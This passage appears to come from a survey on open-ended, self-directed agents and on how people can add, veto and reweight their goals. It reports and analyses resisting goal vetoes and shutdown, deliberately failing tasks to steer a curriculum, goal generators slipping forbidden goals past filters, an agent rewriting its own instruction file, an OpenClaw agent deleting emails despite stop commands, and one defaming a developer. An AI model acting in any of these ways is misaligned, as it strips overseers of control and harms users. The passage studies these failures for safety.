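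Each of these programs can score a recording of someone's behaviour. Before an agent pursues a proposed goal, an overseer could therefore run the goal's program on recordings of good and bad behaviour to see which ones earn points. This would catch a goal that rewards bad behaviour found in the recordings, but would miss one that rewards only bad behaviour they don't include.

The programming language limits which goals can be expressed. After excluding duplicates and games that broke the experiment's rules, Davidson and colleagues had 106 games. They dropped eight of these, six because they were unclear and two because they were too complex. They also see no obvious way to write a program for "I want to do well in school". Half of the 126 distinct structures in people's games appeared only once, so designers who wrote the language in advance would probably leave many of them out. Davidson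 and colleagues kept extending their language as they translated the games.

People can find a goal confusing even when a formal language defines it exactly. When Davidson and colleagues generated new games automatically, raters judged the games similar in type to human-made ones to be as good as the human-made games. They found the more unusual games harder to understand, by about one point on a five-point scale. Some of these combined elements that made sense separately but didn't form a coherent game. An overseer may therefore have the most trouble understanding the most unusual goals. Davidson and colleagues did not have artificial agents pursue such goals, leaving that to future work.

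*OMNI-EPIC* defines tasks in Python, a general programming language, which removes most limits on what a task can be. Its language model writes code that builds the simulated world, calculates the reward and determines when the episode ends. An overseer needs to read the reward code as well as look at the world, because the same scene can serve opposite goals. In a scene with a ball and a moving target, one reward function might encourage the robot to hit the target and another might penalise any contact.

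The system checks that the code compiles. If it doesn't, the model gets the error messages and up to five chances to fix it before moving on to another, possibly simpler, task. Exploration may therefore lean towards tasks that are easy to program. Code that compiles may still reward something other than the task the model described in English, and no general method can determine in advance everything a program will do. Most of the protection comes from running the code in a physics simulator where the robot has only six actions. The developers hope that the model will eventually modify simulators or write new ones, which would weaken that protection.

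Another option is to let a model propose goals freely, then compile them into a grammar. DECSTR is an early, limited example. After the agent learns its 35 arrangements, a separate component learns to turn sentences into matching arrangements. In five tests, 93% to 99% of the arrangements it produced fitted the sentence. Even when the component made a mistake, the agent could pursue only a goal within the grammar, and software could check that goal against any bans before the arm moved.

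Bans should apply to the compiled goal, not the sentence. The component found 90% to 95% of the arrangements that matched a sentence, so a list of forbidden arrangements built from "get red above green" could miss as many as one in ten, while a rule against any arrangement in which "red is above green" is true would miss none. The policy should also receive only the compiled goal, because given the original sentence, it might act on a part that the grammar couldn't express and nobody had checked.

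Compiling loses any proposal that the grammar can't express, though developers could save the rejected proposals and use them to decide which rules to add. The translation may also miss what the sentence meant. *Towards Teachable Autotelic Agents* (2021) points out that language plays no role while DECSTR learns its skills, so a tutor can't use words to influence that phase.

### Which form suits which stakes

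Akakzia and colleagues came closest to a direct comparison. They trained a second agent that received sentences as goals, without the nine facts in between. It followed 76% of instructions, compared with 89% for DECSTR, and never learned to stack blocks. With up to five attempts, DECSTR reached 99% by trying other arrangements that fitted the instruction, while the other agent stayed at 76%. A third agent, which received exact block positions as goals, learned the 35 arrangements faster than DECSTR, but the component that translated sentences into positions found at most 6% of the matching goals.

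This is good evidence that a well-chosen grammar can help an agent learn and help people supervise it. It doesn't compare a grammar with free generation, because the second agent's goals also came from a fixed list, which had 102 sentences. The LMA3 study compared free goals with a fixed list of 69, but it tested both agents on that same list, so it couldn't measure the benefit of the wider range of goals. None of these studies trained the same agent both ways and measured both how much it learned and how reliably people could forbid goals. LMA3's text kitchen would be an easy place to run that experiment.

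For now, the choice should depend mainly on how much harm a bad goal could do. Free language and code suit a sealed simulation, where a bad goal mostly wastes computing time. Typed templates or compiled proposals are better for a household robot, whose mistakes are usually reversible but whose goals are too numerous for its owner to read. For work with dangerous chemicals or large sums of money, people should use a short list of goals that someone has read in full, add checks on the order in which the agent pursues them, and accept that it will explore very little.

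An automated laboratory is a harder case because it needs new kinds of goals and has dangerous tools. Its agent could explore freely in simulation, compile any goal that involves real equipment into the fixed grammar, and ask a person about any goal that doesn't compile.

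## How people can add goals and share control of the curriculum

Rejecting bad goals doesn't get an agent to practise anything in particular. Someone who wants a kitchen robot to learn to load the dishwasher has to add that goal, which is known as goal injection, and the robot then has to pursue it often enough to learn. There are several ways to do this:

| Method | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
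| Direct instruction | "Load the dishwasher" | The robot may do it once and never return to it |
| Examples in the goal generator's prompt | Three sample goals about clearing up after meals | The generator may copy the wrong feature and propose anything involving plates |
| Demonstration | The owner loads the dishwasher while the robot watches | The robot has to guess which parts of the demonstration mattered |
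| Choosing among proposals | The robot suggests five goals and the owner picks one | The owner can't pick a goal that the robot didn't suggest |
| A standing share of episodes | One practice session in ten goes to goals on the owner's list | Somebody has to keep the list up to date |

People can also put examples in the relabeler's prompt. In LMA3, such examples changed how the agent described its past behaviour, and therefore which goals it collected.

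### What a standing share buys

Suppose the agent would choose goal $g$ with probability $p_{\text{agent}}(g)$, and a person would choose it with probability $p_{\text{human}}(g)$. If the person controls a share $\alpha$ of the episodes, the agent pursues the goal with probability

$$p(g) = (1-\alpha)\,p_{\text{agent}}(g) + \alpha\,p_{\text{human}}(g)$$

With $\alpha = 0.1$, about 1,000 of 10,000 episodes go to the person's goals. If the person lists ten goals and weights them equally, each gets about 100 attempts, even if the agent would never have chosen it. A listed goal that the agent already chose 2% of the time would go from 200 attempts to 280.

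Unless a goal added by a person gets a fixed share of the agent's episodes, the agent may rarely attempt it as newer goals accumulate. LMA3 generated about 9,000 goal descriptions, and an agent that chose uniformly at random from a list that long would attempt any given goal about once every 9,000 episodes.

The agent's own goals still get 90% of the practice they got before, so adding goals is a poor way to get rid of unwanted ones. Getting rid of them requires banning them or changing the weights.

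### Goals just out of reach

Whether 100 attempts at a goal are enough depends on how far the goal is beyond the agent's skills. Suppose the agent can find each unfamiliar step only by luck, with a 10% chance of finding it. If the goal is one step beyond its skills, the agent will succeed about ten times in 100 attempts, which is enough to start learning from. If the goal is three steps beyond, the chance per attempt is one in 1,000, so all 100 attempts will probably fail. The agent can still learn easier lessons from those failures through hindsight relabelling, but it could have learned most of them from its own goals. It succeeds every time at goals it has already mastered and learns little from them.

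The psychologist Lev Vygotsky called the gap between what a learner can do alone and with help the zone of proximal development. *Help Me Explore* (Akakzia, Serris and colleagues, 2022) built a training method around this idea. The method predates current language-model agents, as do the other experiments with added goals below, except the one by Nachkov and colleagues.

The agent GANGSTR controls a simulated robot arm and five blocks, which it can arrange in about 70,000 ways. A program simulates a human partner. It has a map of all the arrangements, with links between those that differ by moving one block, and a list of those the agent has already produced. In a "social" episode, the partner first proposes an arrangement the agent has produced before that is one move away from one it hasn't. If the agent succeeds, the partner immediately proposes the new arrangement. For example, it might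 ask for a tower of three blocks and then a tower of four. If the agent fails at the second goal, it stores the pair to practise later.

Without the partner, the agent never discovered towers of four or five blocks. It found some other arrangements by chance, such as two separate stacks of two, but didn't learn to make them reliably. With the partner setting goals in only 0.2% of episodes, or 20 in every 10,000, it learned all 11 kinds of arrangement in the test. Two automatic methods for choosing among goals the agent had already discovered did worse. One of them favoured goals on which the agent was making progress.

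The partner had more influence than the 0.2% figure suggests. The agent could spend up to half of its remaining episodes rehearsing the pairs it had failed, so the partner's goals could take up about 50% of its practice. Without rehearsal, a 0.2% share wasn't enough, but 20% was.

Agents that received social goals in 5% or 20% of episodes also learned faster than one that received them in every episode. This fits the argument of *Towards Teachable Autotelic Agents*, a roadmap by some of the same researchers. Drawing on education research, it argues that guided play, in which a tutor steps into a child's own exploration to make it more fruitful, works better than direct instruction or free play. It also argues that children should have time to explore before the tutor steps in. GANGSTR's training was similar in that the partner waited until the agent had discovered some easy goals.

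An ordinary person could not have taught GANGSTR, though. According to the roadmap's own checklist, it couldn't learn language well, learn by watching others or recognise when somebody was trying to teach it. The partner sent it goals in its internal format and always knew the limits of its skills. The partner had no preferences and aimed only to help the agent discover every arrangement. The experiment is good evidence that a few well-chosen goals can widen what an agent learns, but it doesn't show that a person could get an agent to focus on what they care about.

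People would at least need to know what the agent can already do. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) describes a language model that writes new tasks for an agent in the game Craftax. The model's prompt includes the agent's success rate on its last task, the skills it showed while training on that task, and its skills in the full game. A person could use the same information to decide what to ask for next.

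### Guiding an agent by comparing and choosing

It is often easier to choose between two options than to write a good goal. Torne, Balsells and colleagues (2023), in *Breadcrumbs to the Goal*, used this in a method called HuGE, for human-guided exploration. A person sees two situations that the robot has reached and says which is closer to a given goal. From these answers, a model learns to estimate the distance $f(s,g)$ between any situation $s$ and the goal $g$. The robot then picks a situation to return to and explore from, with probability

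$$p(s) \propto e^{-\beta f(s,g)}$$

where $\beta$ sets how far it trusts the estimates. With $\beta = 1$, it is about seven times as likely to pick a situation at distance 1 as one at distance 3.

In one experiment, 109 people without special training in 13 countries gave 2,678 answers to guide a simulated kitchen robot. Thirty answers took less than two minutes on average, so the full set took about three hours. The robot learned better from these answers than from synthetic ones. A real robot, starting from five demonstrations, learned to pick up and place objects with about 130 answers over 20 hours of training. The main comparisons with other methods used synthetic feedback.

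Demonstrations can supply comparisons too, because later moments are usually closer to the goal. A demonstration with 20 recorded moments gives 190 pairs.

HuGE uses people's comparisons only to decide where the robot explores. The policy learns separately, from what the robot did, so wrong comparisons slow learning but shouldn't teach the wrong behaviour. Because comparisons only guide exploration, people can't use them to change the goal, which somebody has to set beforehand.

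People have more freedom in interactive evolution, where a program offers variations and a person picks the ones to develop further. On Picbreeder, an image-breeding website, users could continue from pictures that others had published. Together, they evolved a picture of a skull in 74 generations. When researchers made that skull the target, the same algorithm failed to produce it in 20 attempts of 30,000 generations each.

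Woolley and Stanley (2012), in *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution*, tried a similar approach with robots in deceptive mazes. Six people who already knew about evolutionary algorithms looked at the paths of 12 robots at a time and picked promising ones. They could then ask for ordinary variations, for a burst of novelty search, or for automatic optimisation towards the exit. The table shows how many robots each method had to test, on average, to find a solution:

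| Method | Medium maze | Hard maze |
|---|---|---|
| People choosing, with novelty search to help | 6,729 | 7,481 |
| Novelty search alone | 22,116 | 33,320 |
| Reward for following the correct route | 22,594 | 26,954 |
| Reward for getting closer to the exit | 55,066 | Solved in only 4 of 30 runs |

People made only about 30 choices per run, and the runs took five to seven minutes on average. They could see the whole maze, but knowing the route can't explain all of the difference, because the method that rewarded robots for following that route did much worse. People could also see when a robot's path was wobbly or doubled back on itself. They may not have such useful hunches about an agent that writes software or designs experiments.

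### Making an added goal last

An agent can accept a goal and soon lose it, as Nachkov and colleagues' agent did when a user advised it to favour novel tasks. The advice was reasonable because, left alone, the agent kept choosing common programming exercises, such as a calculator, a password generator and several programs for checking square numbers.

The advice disappeared because the agent kept its record of each run in a buffer that emptied when the run ended. A file survived between runs, but it held only what the agent chose to write there. Nachkov and colleagues observed the loss informally and don't report how often it happened, but with this design, any request the agent doesn't write down will be lost when the run ends.

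The agent also sometimes failed to record that it had finished a task, so it set itself the same task again. Telling it to save each task with its actions and the outcome produced the most varied tasks across runs.

For an added goal to last, designers need to save several things in different places:

| What to save | Where | What can happen otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| The goal in the person's own words | A file that the software puts in the generator's prompt every time | The request disappears when the run ends |
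| Its share of practice | The code that selects goals | Newer goals crowd it out |
| The test for success | The reward function | The agent decides for itself what counts |
| Past attempts and outcomes | Long-term memory | The agent repeats finished work or drops a goal it never achieved |
| The skill | The policy's weights or a skill library | The agent remembers the request but can't carry it out |

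The software around the agent should automatically save a person's request to a file the agent can't edit, because an agent that chooses what to remember could leave the request out. Nachkov and colleagues' agent could write to files in the folder that held its own program, so it might have been able to change a request saved there.

Some requests should expire. "Get the kitchen ready for Saturday's guests" is no longer a useful goal on Sunday, but an agent that never drops goals will keep working on it unless somebody sets an end date.

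*Mixed-Initiative Context* (2026) proposes that users and an AI system share control over what the system keeps in its working context. The AI suggests what to keep active, set aside or reuse, and the user can accept, reject, change or override each suggestion. The proposal is for people working with AI on shared tasks, but it would also suit the memory of a self-directed agent, because people could see when the agent was about to lose their advice.

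### Models that redirect agents during a run

An agent can get sidetracked even if it remembers its goal. People can't watch every step, so some researchers have trained other models to intervene. In *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems*, Shen, Gong and colleagues (2026) studied agents that search for answers to questions. In one example, an agent had to identify an actress before moving on to the next part of the question. It found her in its first search, but searched for the same film three more times.

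After each step, Shen and colleagues' supervising model quickly decides whether to intervene. If so, it reasons at greater length and writes an intervention. To train the model, they returned to the same point in a task several times, tried different interventions, and compared the results with those from letting the agent continue undisturbed.

The trained supervisor raised the average score on seven sets of questions from 42.7 to 49.4 out of 100. The score measures overlap with the correct answers. The supervisor stepped in slightly less than once per task. Without this training, the same supervisor raised the score by less than two points. The trained supervisor also improved agents built on three models it had not trained with.

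But supervision can also make things worse. In a team of five agents, an untrained supervisor that stepped in at every handoff lowered the score by 7.1 points and more than doubled the number of turns. After training, the supervisor raised the score by 5.3 points.

Training was possible because all of these agents had assigned questions with known answers. An agent exploring for itself has no such answers to be checked against, and a supervisor may find it hard to tell a useful detour from a waste of time. If the supervisor treats every departure from the current goal as drift, it will remove many of the stepping stones that exploration depends on.

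A supervisor would probably be more useful for protecting the goals a person adds. It could check whether the agent had spent the agreed share of its time on them, and redirect the agent if it hadn't. This would take much less judgement than deciding which of the agent's own ideas were worthwhile.

### Limits on human time and simulated partners

At 20 seconds per goal, the person in the earlier example would need more than five hours to write a new goal for each of their 1,000 episodes. At *Help Me Explore*'s rate of 0.2%, it would take about seven minutes. The person can also reuse goals, but a short list soon fills up with goals the agent has mastered or still can't achieve. Woolley and Stanley cite earlier work that found people usually tire of interactive evolution after 10 to 20 generations.

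A robot that asks for help less often needs fewer answers from people but more practice, as happened in one of Torne and colleagues' simulations. The human time saved is worth the extra practice in a fast simulation, but not on a slow physical robot.

Researchers often avoid the problem by simulating the person. Colas and colleagues used a language model in place of a person in LMA3, partly because current algorithms learn too slowly to interact with people in real time. But results with simulated people may not carry over to real ones. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) tested a GPT-4o customer-service agent with both real and simulated customers. The agent's success rate ranged from 67% to 76% when only the model playing the customer changed.

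They then asked people in four countries to do some of the same tasks. For participants in the United States, the agent's success rate differed from its rate with simulated customers by an average of 15 percentage points across difficulty levels. The gap was about 12 points for speakers of Standard American English and 20 for speakers of African American Vernacular English. On the hardest tasks, the agent never succeeded with simulated customers but succeeded 31% of the time with people. Part of that difference could be luck, because the researchers had chosen those tasks after the agent failed all five trial runs. But this wouldn't explain why the success rate on other tasks fell from 60% in simulation to 39% with people.

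In *UserRL* (2025), which trains agents to work with users, models generally did better with real people than with simulated users. Only five people took part, all computer science PhD students, so the researchers treat the result as preliminary. Both studies used assigned tasks. A simulated partner that proposes goals could be less realistic, because it has to imitate what people want as well as how they talk.

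### When people start to want what the agent offers

The formula for sharing control treats the person's choices as independent of the agent's. They may not be if the person mostly chooses from the agent's suggestions. In the extreme case, someone who picks suggestions at random will choose each goal exactly as often as the agent suggests it. Then $p_{\text{human}} = p_{\text{agent}}$, and the formula gives

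$$p(g) = (1-\alpha)\,p_{\text{agent}}(g) + \alpha\,p_{\text{agent}}(g) = p_{\text{agent}}(g)$$

The value of $\alpha$ no longer matters. A person could approve every goal the agent pursued and have no influence on what it learned.

Real people don't choose at random, but what they are looking for can change during a search. Woolley and Stanley think this is likely, though they didn't measure it. They see it as a strength because it lets people follow up unexpected discoveries, as Picbreeder's users did. Changing preferences are more of a problem for someone trying to control an agent. If a robot keeps suggesting elaborate desserts to an owner who wanted help with cleaning, the owner may end up choosing the best dessert, and the record will show that the robot did what its owner chose.

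As a precaution, people can write down some goals before they see the agent's suggestions, then review the list every few weeks. The list shouldn't automatically override what they want now, because they may have changed their minds for good reasons. But if the agent hasn't practiced any of the original goals, the owner should at least ask why.

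## Forbidding or reweighting goals, and whether agents would resist

The owner of a kitchen robot that keeps practising elaborate desserts may want it to practise them less, or never. One way to do this is to give each goal a weight. If the agent would choose goal $g$ with probability $p(g)$, and the owner gives it the weight $w(g)$, its new probability $p'(g)$ is proportional to $p(g)\,w(g)$:

$$p'(g) = \frac{p(g)\,w(g)}{\sum_{g'} p(g')\,w(g')}$$

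A weight of 0 vetoes a goal. Dividing by the sum makes the new probabilities add up to 1, so any practice taken from one goal goes to the others. *OMNI* gives boring tasks such tiny weights that it nearly vetoes them.

Because of that sum, a goal's share of practice changes by a somewhat smaller factor than its weight. If desserts take up 40% of the robot's practice, halving their weight brings them down to 25%, not 20%. If the robot chooses a goal 2% of the time, multiplying its weight by ten raises its share to about 17%. Reweighting can't help with a goal the agent never proposes, so a person has to add it.

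### How much gets past a filter

When an agent writes its goals freely, a veto depends on a classifier, which will make mistakes.

Suppose 5% of an agent's proposals belong to a forbidden class, and the filter misses 10% of these but accepts every permitted goal. Out of 10,000 proposals, 500 are forbidden. The filter rejects 450 of them and accepts the other 50 along with the 9,500 permitted goals, so about 0.52% of the accepted goals are forbidden.

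A stricter filter would let fewer forbidden goals through but would also reject more permitted ones. If it missed 1% of the forbidden goals and rejected 20% of the permitted ones, about seven in every 10,000 accepted goals would be forbidden, and the agent would lose 1,900 permitted goals. Those would probably include many of the most unusual goals, which are the hardest to classify and often the most useful for exploration.

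Whether 52 in 10,000 is acceptable depends on what the agent might do. Fifty-two attempts to waste food would ruin a few apples, but a single attempt to mix bleach with vinegar could hurt someone.

### What a veto leaves uncovered

A filter that checks only an agent's goals can miss forbidden actions the agent takes to achieve them. Suppose an owner forbids a robot to unplug the fridge, and the robot sets itself the goal of vacuuming behind the fridge. The goal passes the filter, and the robot unplugs the fridge to move it. Designers can run the same filter on subgoals if the agent writes them down, but many policies choose actions directly from a goal without writing subgoals.

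Side effects are harder to forbid because they may never be goals at any level. The robot can cause the food to spoil without intending to. A lock on the socket would prevent this whatever the robot's goal, so people should also restrict actions when the harm is serious.

A veto may not stop the agent from learning the forbidden skill. A robot that must never practise opening the medicine cabinet might open it by accident while looking for a cup. Hindsight relabelling would then record the episode as a successful attempt to open the cabinet and train the robot on it, so the veto has to cover relabelling too.

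Ecoffet and colleagues describe a similar problem, which they call selective discovery, of finding desirable results without ever trying catastrophic ones. They propose a test using the Innovation Engine, the program that evolved images for many categories at once. Given lists of wanted and unwanted categories, the program would have to produce good images for the wanted categories without ever finding good ones for the unwanted categories. In a simpler test, an algorithm would have to discover as many new behaviours as possible without trying any that crashed into a wall.

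Forbidding a category of goals is difficult because goals can be stepping stones to other goals. Work in a permitted category could lead to a forbidden one, and banning a category could also block the route to something people wanted.

### When the generator learns from the filter

Some designers may also train the goal generator on the goals that pass the filter. The effect of this training depends on whether the filter's mistakes are random or systematic.

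If the filter's misses are random, each round of training removes about 90% of the remaining forbidden goals, and the number that get through soon becomes negligible. If the filter always misses the same kinds of goal, training removes only the forbidden goals that it catches. In the earlier example, the forbidden share of proposals would fall from 5% to about 0.5%, but the filter, which used to catch 90% of forbidden proposals, would now catch none. Its rejection rate would drop to zero, and anyone monitoring it might conclude that the generator had learned the rule.

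The leak can also grow if the generator earns rewards for something else, such as novelty. Once most permitted goals are familiar, the forbidden goals that the filter misses may be among the few novel ones left. Suppose each round of training doubles the odds that the generator proposes one of these missed goals. Their share would rise from 0.5% to about 14% after five rounds and 84% after ten. The doubling rate is made up, but the upward trend is realistic because training reinforces whatever passes the filter and earns a reward, whether or not the generator is trying to deceive anyone.

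People can catch this by checking a random sample of the accepted goals by hand. They can also keep a second filter that has no influence on training, so the generator doesn't adapt to that filter's mistakes.

### Why an agent might defend its goals

An agent resists when it acts to keep a goal because someone might take it away, so a generator whose goals merely drift past its filter is not resisting.

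In 2008, the AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued that capable agents would have a reason to resist changes to their goals, almost whatever those goals were. An agent that judges the future by its present goal will expect to achieve less of that goal if someone changes it, so it has a reason to keep the goal as it is. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead", so the agent also has a reason to avoid being switched off, even if it has no survival instinct.

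Nate Soares and colleagues studied the opposite property, corrigibility, in 2015. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) quotes their definition, under which a corrigible system cooperates when its creators try to correct it, even though rational agents by default have incentives to resist. Soares and colleagues set four conditions for an agent with a shutdown button, and each has a rough equivalent for an agent whose goals people can veto:

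| Shutdown | Veto on a goal |
|---|---|
| The agent has an incentive to shut down when someone presses the button | It drops the goal when someone forbids it |
| It has no incentive to prevent the pressing | It doesn't hide or reword the goal to avoid a veto |
| It has no incentive to press the button itself | It doesn't provoke vetoes to get out of difficult goals |
| It creates other agents only if they obey shutdown too | It doesn't hand the forbidden goal to a helper |

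*AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) divides the proposed remedies into indifference, ignorance and uncertainty. Designers make an agent indifferent by adjusting its reward so that it does equally well whether or not people intervene. Soares and colleagues found that this approach could at best make an agent indifferent between disabling its off switch and switching itself off. Although such an agent would have no reason to fight its owner, it would also have no reason to keep the switch working.

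An ignorant agent behaves as if nobody will intervene. Suppose a robot can earn 10 points in the kitchen, where its owner interrupts it half the time, or 7 points in the hall, where nobody does. If it learns from its average results, it will value the kitchen at 5 and start avoiding its owner. A method called Q-learning instead values each step by assuming the robot will act as well as possible afterwards. If an interruption only overrides the robot's choice of action, the kitchen keeps its value of 10. Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong showed in 2016 that, with some limits on how often people interrupt, such methods can learn the policy that would be best if nobody interfered.

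Interruptions could still skew which goals an agent chooses for itself. Fang and colleagues' robot samples tasks more often when it does badly at them. If a robot like this counted interruptions as failures, repeatedly stopping it partway through a task would make it choose that task more often. Designers should therefore record interruptions separately from failures.

### The off-switch game

The third remedy is to make the agent uncertain about what people want. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a robot that tries to do what is best for a person but doesn't know exactly what that is. The robot can act without asking, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person decide.

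Suppose the robot thinks an action has a 60% chance of being worth +10 to the person and a 40% chance of being worth −10. The person knows which it is and will stop the robot if the action is bad:

| Robot's choice | If the action is good | If the action is bad | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act without asking | +10 | −10 | 2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Propose the action and wait | +10 | 0 | 6 |

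Waiting is worth 6 and the next best choice is worth 2, so the robot gains 4 by leaving the off switch alone. In general, if $U$ is the action's value to the person and $\pi(U)$ is the probability that the person allows an action of that value, the gain is

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[\pi(U)\,U] - \max\{\mathbb{E}[U],\,0\}$$

A robot that already knows everything about what the person wants learns nothing from the off switch, so it gains nothing by waiting. If it is certain that the action is worth +10, acting and waiting are both worth 10. If it is certain that the action is bad, it can switch itself off without waiting for the person.

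People also make mistakes. Suppose the person makes the right call with probability $q$, and the robot assigns probability $p$ to the action being good, where $p$ is at least one half. The gain from deferring in this example is then $10(q-p)$, so the robot should defer only if $q$ is greater than $p$. If the person is right 90% of the time, the robot should defer when $p = 0.6$ but overrule them when $p = 0.95$.

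A robot can be right to deny someone access to its off switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't let its passenger switch it off. But an overconfident robot would treat competent adults the same way. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) finds that when the person is not fully rational, a robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about what the person wants.

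Designers can't simply make the robot as uncertain as possible, because it would then be useless. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that a robot can produce the most value when its uncertainty matches the evidence. Too much uncertainty reduces this value more when the robot has many actions to choose from, as an open-ended agent usually does.

Their model also assumes that the robot can learn what the person wants only from that person. They point out that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, use those sources to learn what the person wants, and then decide whether to shut down. This assumption seriously limits how well the model applies to agents designed to explore.

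### When the agent's model is wrong

Carey (2017) objected in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* that a robot's uncertainty only helps if the truth is among the possibilities it considers. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the broader framework behind the off-switch game, a robot learns what a person wants by interacting with them.

In Carey's example, a risky action is worth either 2 or −50 to the person, with equal probability, and a safe action is worth 1. The person knows the value of the risky action and can advise the AI. But in 10% of cases, a programming error has reversed a sign, so the AI thinks the two possible values are 2 and 54. It is still uncertain which is correct, but both are greater than 1, so it ignores the advice and takes the risky action. The person therefore loses 50 in 5% of games, an average loss of 2.5 per game. Since the person can never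 win more than 2, they lose on average by playing.

Giving the person a shutdown command doesn't help, because the faulty AI expects to gain by ignoring it. Carey then tried several fixes:

| Fix | Result |
|---|---|
| Code that forces the AI to obey a shutdown command | The person can earn 0.9 on average |
| The same code, but the AI can take a route that avoids the button | The faulty AI takes that route |
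| A large reward for shutting down | AIs that work correctly shut down too, and the person earns nothing |
| A reward for shutting down equal to what the AI would otherwise expect | It works if avoiding the button costs the AI a little, but fails if avoiding it brings a small benefit |

The off-switch game result still holds when its assumptions do, but people most need an off switch when the agent's model is wrong. Carey therefore argues for systems whose obedience depends on fewer assumptions, such as only that one small, verified piece of code works correctly. A veto in the code that selects goals would fit that description if the agent couldn't bypass it.

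### Would an agent defend a goal it set itself?

Most of this theory concerns agents with one lasting goal. Autotelic agents usually pursue a goal for one episode and then switch to another. If the policy earns reward only for the current goal, it loses no reward when a person forbids that goal for future episodes. The agent may still have a reason to avoid being stopped partway through an episode, but it has no reason to keep the goal in the curriculum.

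The meta-objective can last much longer than any single goal. Suppose an agent plans its actions to maximise how much it learns over the next year. It expects to learn 20 units from goals involving electricity, which its owner is about to forbid. If it could prevent the veto by giving up practice worth 3 units, it would gain 17 units overall. The agent benefits from keeping these goals available, even though it has no attachment to any particular one.

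Which goals an agent has reason to stop people from forbidding or reweighting depends on its meta-objective. An agent that maximises learning progress has the most reason to protect the goals on which it expects to improve fastest, and no reason to protect a goal it has already mastered, since it has nothing more to learn from it. An agent that seeks novelty has more reason to protect goals it hasn't tried than goals it has pursued many times. In both cases, people may find it easier to forbid a kind of goal before the agent discovers how much learning progress or novelty it offers.

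A reason to resist matters only if the agent can do something about it. This depends on whether the policy, which chooses the actions, can influence the sampler, which chooses the next goal:

| The policy earns reward for | It can't influence the sampler | It can influence the sampler |
|---|---|---|
| The current goal only | No reason to resist a future veto and no means | Means but little reason |
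| Long-run novelty or learning | A reason but no means | Both |

A sampler can seek learning progress without putting the agent in the bottom row. In many systems, the sampler is separate code that tracks the agent's progress and picks the next goal, while the policy, which acts in the world, earns reward only for achieving that goal. Only the sampler has a long-run aim, and it can't act in the world.

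Keeping the policy from influencing the sampler is harder, because most samplers respond to the agent's results. Consider a robot that uses Fang and colleagues' rule, which weights each task by its failure rate. The robot has two tasks, and it can succeed at the easy one 90% of the time and the hard one 30% of the time. If it always tries its best, the weights are 0.1 and 0.7, so it gets the easy task 12.5% of the time and succeeds in 37.5% of its episodes overall.

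If the policy deliberately fails the easy task more often, so that it succeeds only 70% of the time, the sampler will assign it that task in 30% of episodes, and its overall success rate will rise to 42%. A policy would have an incentive to do this only if it were rewarded for its total over many episodes, because each deliberate failure lowers the reward for that episode. Such a policy could steer its own curriculum without editing any files. Fang and colleagues don't report anything like this, but designers who extend a policy's rewards across episodes should watch for it.

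Many language-model agents don't have this separation, because the same model proposes the goals and carries them out. If it can also edit its prompt or its list of banned goals, it can undo a veto. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* considers an extreme version of this.

In that 2025 paper, shutting down gives the agent no reward, while another action permanently replaces its reward with a constant more than twice the most it could ordinarily get. An agent that only maximises expected reward would have little reason to choose shutdown instead.

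It is less clear whether language-model agents have a reason to resist. Nobody computes a reward while they run, so an instruction such as "maximize your long-term creative impact" affects them only through how the model interprets it. In some experiments, language models have acted to avoid being shut down, so a model may resist a veto even if its instructions don't mention survival. Ecoffet and colleagues point out that it may be hard to tell whether an agent produced by open-ended search is indifferent to being turned off.

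The off-switch game suggests one better meta-objective, which is for the agent to look for goals that people would want it to pursue, knowing that its estimate may be wrong. A person's veto is then useful evidence. An agent that maximises novelty according to a fixed formula gains nothing by heeding a veto, because the veto gives it no information about how novel a goal is. A model of interestingness could serve as the better meta-objective if it kept learning from people's vetoes, but Carey's objection would apply if the model were fixed and mistaken.

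### Forgetting and resisting in OpenClaw

Sheth and colleagues cite two incidents in which a standing instruction failed without any clear resistance from the agent. Both involve OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that can work on a user's email and files without supervision.

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who directs alignment research at Meta's superintelligence lab, asked her OpenClaw agent to suggest which emails to archive or delete. According to TechBriefly's *OpenClaw AI agent ignores instructions wipes 200 emails for Meta director* (2026), she added, "don't action until I tell you to." The agent had behaved well for weeks on a small test inbox, but it started deleting emails without asking when she used it on her much larger main inbox.

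The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records Yue's explanation that the agent lost the instruction during context compaction, in which software shortens an agent's working memory when it gets too long. She repeatedly told it to stop, but had to end the process on the computer running it. TechBriefly reports that the agent deleted more than 200 emails, while the database records only an attempt. *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that Yue called it a "rookie mistake".

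If Yue's explanation is right, the agent forgot the veto, which would explain its behavior without any opposition to the veto. The failed stop commands are more worrying, but they aren't good evidence of resistance either, because an agent in the middle of a long job may not process new messages in time. One way to test for resistance is to repeat the instruction and check that the agent has received it. An agent that had forgotten should then comply, while a resisting agent might carry on or look for a way around the instruction.

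An agent that forgets an instruction can do as much damage as one that resists it, but forgetting is easier to fix. If the email account doesn't let the agent delete anything, the agent can't delete emails even if it forgets its owner's instruction. The incident also shows that a test on a small inbox can mislead, because the agent's memory may never fill up enough for it to forget the instruction.

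In the second case, an OpenClaw agent reportedly scheduled a nightly job that added new behavioural instructions to SOUL.md, the file that describes its character. Its owner noticed the change in behaviour only two weeks later. The evidence is thin, because Sheth and colleagues rely on a single post by CrewClaw about agent permissions.

Another OpenClaw agent, MJ Rathbun, is much better documented. It published an attack on Scott Shambaugh, a maintainer of the Python plotting library Matplotlib, after he rejected its code. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports that the person running the agent came forward anonymously in mid-February and called it a "social experiment".

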